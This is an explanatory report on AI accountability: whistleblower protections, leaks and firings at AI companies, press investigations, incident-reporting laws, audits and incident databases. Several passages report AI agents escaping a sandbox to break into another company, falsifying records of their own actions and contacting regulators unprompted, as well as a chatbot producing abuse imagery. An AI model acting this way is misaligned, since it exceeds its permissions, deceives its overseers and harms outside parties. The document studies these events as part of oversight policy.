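Workers who train a chatbot see material that most of their colleagues never do. xAI employed people to read, label and transcribe conversations used to train Grok. In September 2025, Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, including user requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to AIWI's summary, Grok had produced such material in some cases, and one worker quit because there was so much of it.

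AIWI also states that xAI made no reports to the authorities, but its evidence does not establish this. It cites xAI's lack of reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, but the workers spoke in September 2025. Many people also used Grok through X, which was then a separate company and files its own reports. The workers could not confirm the claim or rule it out either, because someone who flags an image to a supervisor rarely learns where the report goes next. NCMEC's own records would be better evidence.

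The story had less effect than AIWI suggests. Authorities in France and Malaysia opened the criminal investigations that AIWI credits to it in response to Grok's altered pictures, after those had spread across X in January 2026. xAI's own workers had publicly warned in September 2025 that people were asking Grok for abuse images, but nobody with the power to change the product acted in time, and Grok was still producing sexualised images of children four months later.

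Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, had more success under his own name. He tested the company's image generator in his spare time in late 2023 and found that it produced violent and sexual scenes from innocent requests. Jones reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. In March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board. Soon after the broadcaster CNBC covered his letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. AIWI lists him as still working there, so going public doesn't always end a career. It probably helped that anyone could enter the same prompts and confirm his findings.

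### What the law protects

American law usually protects an employee who reports a danger at a private company only if the report concerns a specific kind of wrongdoing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that much of what worries people at AI companies isn't illegal. The Meta rules, for example, let a chatbot flirt with a child, which is alarming, but an employee might have struggled to name a law that this broke.

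California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job at an advanced-AI developer includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

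Most of the incidents described so far fall far below the threshold. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the people who labelled data at xAI, because their job isn't risk management and abuse images don't fit the definition of a catastrophe. An older California law would cover them better, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the police or a supervisor. It would do little for an engineer who foresees a lawful but dangerous release.

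In the European Union, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets insiders file reports and exchange messages with officials anonymously, in any official EU language. The EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. But most leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco who uses the tool would have to rely mainly on her anonymity, because European law is unlikely to stop a Californian employer from firing her.

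#### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law involving AI or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress.

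An employee who won a retaliation claim could get her job back with double back pay. She would have to show only that her report was a contributing factor in her employer's decision, which matters because employers nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court would have the same difficulty without internal records.

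*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill of the same name but lists several gaps. The bill protects people who work for an AI company but not staff at an outside evaluator such as METR, who may read the same transcripts. It doesn't cover breaches of state law, although states have written most American AI rules. It also doesn't address visas, and an engineer whose visa depends on her employer may fear losing the visa more than losing her salary.

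Their most important objection is to the phrase in the bill that protects reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. After the alert of 27 June, responders at OpenAI investigated and then let the test continue. If an engineer had disagreed and gone to a regulator, OpenAI could have argued that it had looked into the problem and responded appropriately, so the law did not protect her. She would have had to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. Giving a company the chance to fix a fault before outsiders hear of it has some merit, but a requirement to report internally first, with exceptions for urgent cases, would do that more clearly.

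LawAI, an American legal research group, argues that such protections would impose little burden on companies and would help the government learn about risks. Politicians of both parties seem to agree. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Representative Jay Obernolte's office included a section on retaliation in its draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. But the bill had not become law by late August. Efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

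#### Talking to the press

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Workers, contractors and others with a work-related link to the company | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Main subjects | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of federal law on AI |
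| Does it cover telling a journalist? | No | Yes, in an emergency or after official channels fail | No |

The press was the main route to the public in most of AIWI's 16 cases, so most of those insiders would have had no protection under SB 53 or the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the European directive does. A right to go to the press at any time would be harder to justify, because a regulator can keep a security flaw secret, while a newspaper article would make it public. The case for protection is stronger when an insider has waited months for an official reply.

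### Company policies

Until laws are updated, employees depend largely on their companies' promises. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its exit agreements. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public.

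Later that year, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets employees check their protections before they need them, and lets outsiders spot gaps. To show whether managers follow the policy, a company would also have to publish how many reports it received and what it did about them.

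A promise of anonymity can be hard to keep. AIWI summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents. The staff gave it news articles, and it looked for employees who had seen the information in them. A company is entitled to look for people who steal its secrets, but the same search would also find someone who had told a reporter about a danger.

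### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Early press reports said they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

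The researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on 8 October. It describes three quite different cases:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter says he tried to follow company policies that were still being written as the investigation went on.
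- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

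All three deny being the source for an article in The Information about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

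The two sides disagree most directly about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI has not published the policies or said what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge the cases of Korbak and Balesni. Wang's case depends on other facts, such as whether she opened one message or many, and access records could probably show that.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its employees share. METR and Redwood received raw reasoning and private messages from OpenAI's agents on agreed terms, and a company that can't trust its staff to respect such terms may stop giving evaluators access. But whatever OpenAI's motives were, the next person in Korbak's job has good reason to tell METR as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take OpenAI very little effort and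 would help the remaining employees even if all three dismissals were justified.

Whistleblower laws would probably not have helped any of the three. They say they were doing their normal work, and none describes reporting wrongdoing to an authority. An outside evaluator isn't an approved recipient of reports under SB 53 or the proposed federal law. If companies come to rely on organisations like METR for oversight, legislators should consider protecting employees who answer an evaluator's questions honestly.

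### What reporters find without a leak

Reporters can investigate a government's AI systems without help from insiders, because freedom-of-information laws let them request public records. In 2016, Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and searched court records to see which defendants faced new charges within two years.

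| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not charged again, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those charged again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share charged again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows. Both descriptions of the data are correct.

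Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group will reoffend, compared with 30 in the second. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 20 who won't reoffend, which is 40% of the 50 non-reoffenders. In the second, it flags 30 people, including 12 who won't reoffend, which is 17% of the 70 non-reoffenders. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. Researchers soon proved that no tool can avoid this kind of conflict when the groups' rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect.

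The reporters therefore found a real pattern but could not settle whether it was unfair. New charges are also an imperfect measure of new crimes, because the police may catch members of one group more often. ProPublica published its data and code, so Northpointe and academics could check the analysis and argue about what it meant.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, has used similar methods to investigate European welfare systems. Rotterdam had used a model to rank about 30,000 people on benefits each year by their estimated risk of fraud, and investigators called in some of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the model and the data behind it. In 2023 they published tests in which they changed one detail of an invented person at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking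 poor Dutch could raise the score. The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after its own auditors criticised it, but the reporters showed the public how it worked.

Other agencies refused to release as much. Sweden's social insurance agency would not explain its fraud model, so Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used data that a government inspectorate had gathered for its own review. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes.

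Private AI companies don't have to answer such requests. Reporters can still test the products, as *The Wall Street Journal* did with Meta's chatbots and Reuters did with Grok, but they usually need insiders to explain a company's decisions.

### When local newspapers close

The press can also change behaviour before anyone writes a story, because managers know that a reporter might find out about misconduct. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter measured this effect in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2022). They used federal records to track violations, such as pollution and unsafe working conditions, at the local plants and offices of large listed companies in American towns where a newspaper closed.

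After a closure, violations at these sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. The much larger rise in penalties may mean that the offences became more serious. The economists found that local economic conditions did not explain the rise, even though newspapers tend to close in places that are already struggling. The figures may be too low because they include only violations that regulators caught, and regulators may catch fewer without a local paper to tip them off.

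The result doesn't apply directly to AI. The leading AI companies attract reporters from all over the world, so one newspaper's closure would hardly change how closely the press watches them. The result is more relevant to the hospitals, councils and small software firms that use AI with little press coverage. If a town's benefits office buys a faulty model, a local reporter may be the only journalist who would request the records.

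### What leaks and press attention cost

Some secrets deserve protection. An employee who tells a reporter how to get around a model's safeguards may help the next attacker, and one who hands over chat logs exposes the users who wrote them. Even a leak about safety can backfire, as Korbak and colleagues say the article on less monitorable designs did. Most of what AIWI's sources revealed, such as Meta's chatbot rules, carried little danger of this kind.

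Insiders and reporters also make mistakes. In June 2023, many news outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The story came from a conference talk by an Air Force colonel, who then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. Several outlets had published the story before checking whether the simulation had taken place. An employee who sees only part of a system can also mislead a reporter unintentionally, and a company that can't reveal confidential details will find it hard to correct the story.

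Official channels also have to spend money handling mistaken reports. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Some of the other tips were surely useful, and many of the rewards relate to earlier years, but an AI whistleblower office would need enough staff to sort through a large number of reports. If it left good reports unread, it would confirm the fear that nobody acts on them.

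Press attention also goes to striking stories, as it does in corporate fraud. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. According to Lau and colleagues, the letter warned of existential risk. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that it brought together three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. But even this much attention may not produce a law, since Lau and colleagues also report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month.

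Duller failures get far less coverage. Many healthcare organisations, for example, kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. A model that misses sick patients produces no screenshot or dramatic letter, though it may well do more harm than many of the chatbot answers that make the news. Editors can't be expected to ignore what readers want, so it should be someone's job to look for these faults.

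### AI systems that report wrongdoing

AI agents increasingly read the same emails and files as employees, which raises the question of whether they should report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported it. When testers gave the model access to email, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence that a fictitious company had falsified a drug trial, it wrote to regulators and journalists.

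An agent has no career to lose and can read far more than any employee. But it may see only a few of the relevant documents, and someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent person. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 had misread strong signs that their targets were real, so it would be unwise to trust a similar model to decide who is a criminal. Most of the agent's alarms would also be false, as they are with companies' misuse classifiers. In its January 2026 guidelines for Claude, Anthropic allows that reporting wrongdoing might be justified in principle, but tells the model to rule it out for now unless it has authorisation. An agent can still raise its concern with the person it is working for, which is useful if that person isn't responsible for the wrongdoing.

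## Regulators, auditors and compulsory reporting

Whistleblowers and reporters can reveal a problem only if somebody chooses to speak. Under a reporting law, a company whose staff discover a certain kind of incident must tell a particular authority by a deadline or risk a fine. The public may still not find out about the incident.

A company can report only what it has noticed, and its own staff decide whether an event fits the legal definition. Suppose a company's systems cause 100 serious incidents in a year. The company notices 50 of them, its lawyers classify 20 as reportable, and it files 18 reports. If heavier fines made the company file all 20, the regulator would receive two more reports. If the definition covered all 50 and the company still filed 90% of reportable incidents, the regulator would receive 27 more. Neither change would reveal the 50 incidents the company missed.

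### What each law requires

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report. Three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
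- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

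New York adopted the same definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

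| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
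| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Publicity | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Confidential |

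Both American laws also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools and some medical devices. It was due to start in August 2026, but European lawmakers have moved to postpone it until at least December 2027.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, so a company that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies can argue that the 15 days have not begun. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) addresses this by also counting from when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

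The American fines are small. SB 53 fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold also have to report, but neither state sets a fine for those that don't.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The form must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a victim is unlikely to know. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to request them.

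The number of reports California has received isn't public, and officials don't have to produce their first summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She added that no company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If the first summary shows no reports, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no qualifying incidents or whether companies missed them or classified them as something else.

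### An internal test that breaks into another company

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal hacking test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining clause concerns deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws. METR and Redwood later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which might count as deceiving the developer. They published this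 on 26 August, however, 16 days after Snow spoke. A regulator would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that it didn't.

New York's law was not yet in force, and it would have led to the same result because it uses the same definition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that also covered some events that had not yet led to harm. Under that version, OpenAI would have found it harder to treat the break-in as unreportable.

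The EU's code probably required a report, since it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches with a five-day deadline. OpenAI might have argued that a few stolen credentials did not amount to serious harm under the Act itself. If the code applied, the deadline was 25 July, five days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved. OpenAI publicly announced its role on 21 July, sooner than any of the three laws would have required it to inform an official.

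When OpenAI's staff first noticed in May that agents had reached the internet without permission, none of these rules clearly required a report, because nobody outside the company had been harmed yet. A broader law that covered near misses would have been more useful then, since it could have led someone outside the company to ask questions weeks before the break-in.

A hacked company can have a stricter duty to disclose the breach than the company whose agents caused it. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. If OpenAI's agents had taken enough personal data from Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to tell its users, while OpenAI could have stayed silent.

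#### How the rules may change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

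In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order may not be enough to widen SB 53's reporting duty. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident. Unless another law lets officials change that definition, the legislature would have to do it. New York's new office, by contrast, can add reporting requirements by regulation.

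*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments write stricter rules, but says California needs to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports both points. California now has evidence that its definition is too narrow, but that evidence came from the companies' voluntary disclosures and from outsiders.

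### Crash reports from automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal car-safety regulator, has used a broader reporting rule for automated cars since June 2021. It ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes if an automated driving system, or driver-assistance software that both steers and controls speed, was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A first report was due within one day if, for example, someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 and now allows five days for the most serious crashes.

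A company has to report these crashes whether or not its software was at fault, which leaves much less to the company's judgement than a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" does. A similar rule for AI agents could require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, regardless of the damage or why the agent appeared to do it. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the four Claude break-ins.

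But even when the reporting trigger is clear, a company can report only the crashes it learns about. When NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022, covering about ten months, they included 130 crashes with automated driving systems and 392 with driver assistance. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392. It had many cars on the road with such software, and those cars transmit crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

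AI incident reporting would have the same problem. A developer that keeps full logs and searches them would have more incidents to report than one that deletes them after a week. A reporting law should also set a minimum standard for keeping and reviewing logs, so that it doesn't punish the careful developer.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

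Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day they met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the taxis. Cruise later said it had played the full video, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The Cruise staff at the meeting had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The clip that Cruise showed to reporters ended before the dragging began.

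The DMV learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again, and got the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, out of the first written reports it filed with NHTSA under the federal reporting rule.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead them. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million.

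These fines were trivial for Cruise, into which General Motors had put billions. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. California can't take a model off the market under SB 53, so an AI company that files a misleading report risks much less.

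The case also shows why regulators should compare what they have received. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let officials pass incident reports to other governments, but neither requires it. Regulators should ask for the underlying record along with the company's summary. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its reporting duty by giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and a note on whether the incident involved internal use. Cruise could have written a short, accurate statement that its taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, and left out that the taxi then dragged her.

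### What an audit would add

An auditor could check what a reporting law leaves to the company, such as whether anyone reads the alerts and how staff classify incidents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine AI companies' safety and security practices using confidential records, staff interviews and the models. They want auditors to cover the whole organisation, because a company can test a model well and still handle a warning badly. The METR and Redwood review excluded the handling of warnings.

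Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit:

- Level 1 is a review of a particular system within a limited time, which relies heavily on what the company says. It matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and looks at risks across the company. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
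- Levels 3 and 4 would rely on still fewer assumptions, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at these levels.

An auditor working at the first two levels could therefore miss something that managers had hidden. External auditors found only about 2% of the corporate fraud cases in ACFE's survey, so there is little reason to expect more from audits of AI companies.

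Companies could also employ their own auditors. An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board, which should make it harder for an executive to suppress a finding. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three layers. Model audits test the model's behaviour and dangerous abilities, audits of the surrounding systems check logging, access controls and incident response, and governance audits examine who makes decisions and whether warnings reach them.

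They consider model audits the most direct kind, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. They cite a figure from 2024 that major models came out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three models behind by the time of the next one. Governance is a good place to start because it changes more slowly and costs less to audit. An internal auditor who followed a few serious alerts from start to finish might have found before July that warnings were not reaching OpenAI's leaders.

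The EU's code requires each signatory to decide who will assure its board that it is managing systemic risks properly, but does not require an outside auditor or even a separate internal audit department. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can read the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, and the specialists depend less on the company than the head does. But this arrangement works only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive, and Gomez and colleagues recognise that it is hard to keep auditors independent in companies whose founders are still in charge.

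#### Who pays the auditor

External auditors have the same conflict of interest as invited evaluators if the company chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. New York's law is a possible model. It will divide the cost of the state's new AI office among the large developers, who can't choose which officials review their reports. A state could pay for audits the same way and assign the auditors itself.

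California has started by regulating auditors' qualifications. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and from then on bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

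SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A July 2025 draft would have required one every year from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

There may also be too few qualified people for auditors, companies and regulators to remain independent of one another. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Agencies need people who understand the technology, but most of those people have worked with AI companies or could earn more at one. Requiring a waiting period before people move between these jobs reduces conflicts of interest but worsens the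 shortage.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would place evaluators inside AI laboratories. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

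Permanent evaluators could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. An evaluator at OpenAI with access to security alerts could have asked on 27 June why the hacking test was still running. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each one stays, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, along with a legal right to see records and an authority outside the company to report to. If the company employed them or could remove them, they would have the same problem as its other staff.

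David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new rivals, so they may welcome rules that look burdensome. They may also supply the experts who write the tests. The concern is legitimate, and a government that can block a training run should have to explain its decision and let the company appeal to a court.

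The charge is less convincing against reporting laws like those in California and New York. Their computing threshold excludes nearly all small companies, and a 72-hour report costs little compared with training a model above that threshold. So far, the industry's influence has also tended to weaken these laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Winshell reported that California had weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied. Legislators can guard against both kinds of influence by writing factual triggers into the law, as NHTSA did, and by not letting companies choose their own auditors.

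## What a count of AI cases shows and what it hides

The incident reports that companies file under California, New York and EU law are confidential, so outsiders who want to count AI incidents have to use public databases, which depend mostly on news coverage. A problem that an engineer noticed and quickly fixed will almost never appear in them, while one that a victim described to a reporter probably will. Ranking who discovers AI incidents from these databases therefore tends to undercount engineers relative to victims.

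### How the databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit an article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors apparently submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. The editors don't investigate the incidents themselves. They record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

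AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts and reviews submissions from the public. Its scope is wider and includes disputes such as whether Adobe should have trained an image generator on competitors' images.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to automatically classify groups of related news articles as describing an incident, a hazard or neither. The groups come from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had more than six times as many incidents as AIID, partly because it counts some events more than once.

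Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitters had supplied over 70% of the 657 incidents in AIID, a volunteer database, as of May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may be many people, and another was AIAAIC, a separate incident database. The most common source of articles was *The Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. American cases made up 47% of AIAAIC's entries, compared with 2% from India.

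Submitters' interests can also create the appearance of a trend. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents in AIID involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They warn that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports, so the count may reflect the editors' interests more than the system itself.

### How rarely companies respond

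AIID's founders took inspiration from aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. They hoped AI companies would add similar accounts to the database. Richards and colleagues looked for such accounts in the 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports that the database held as of March 2025. Editors had tagged an official response in 48 of the incidents, or 5%.

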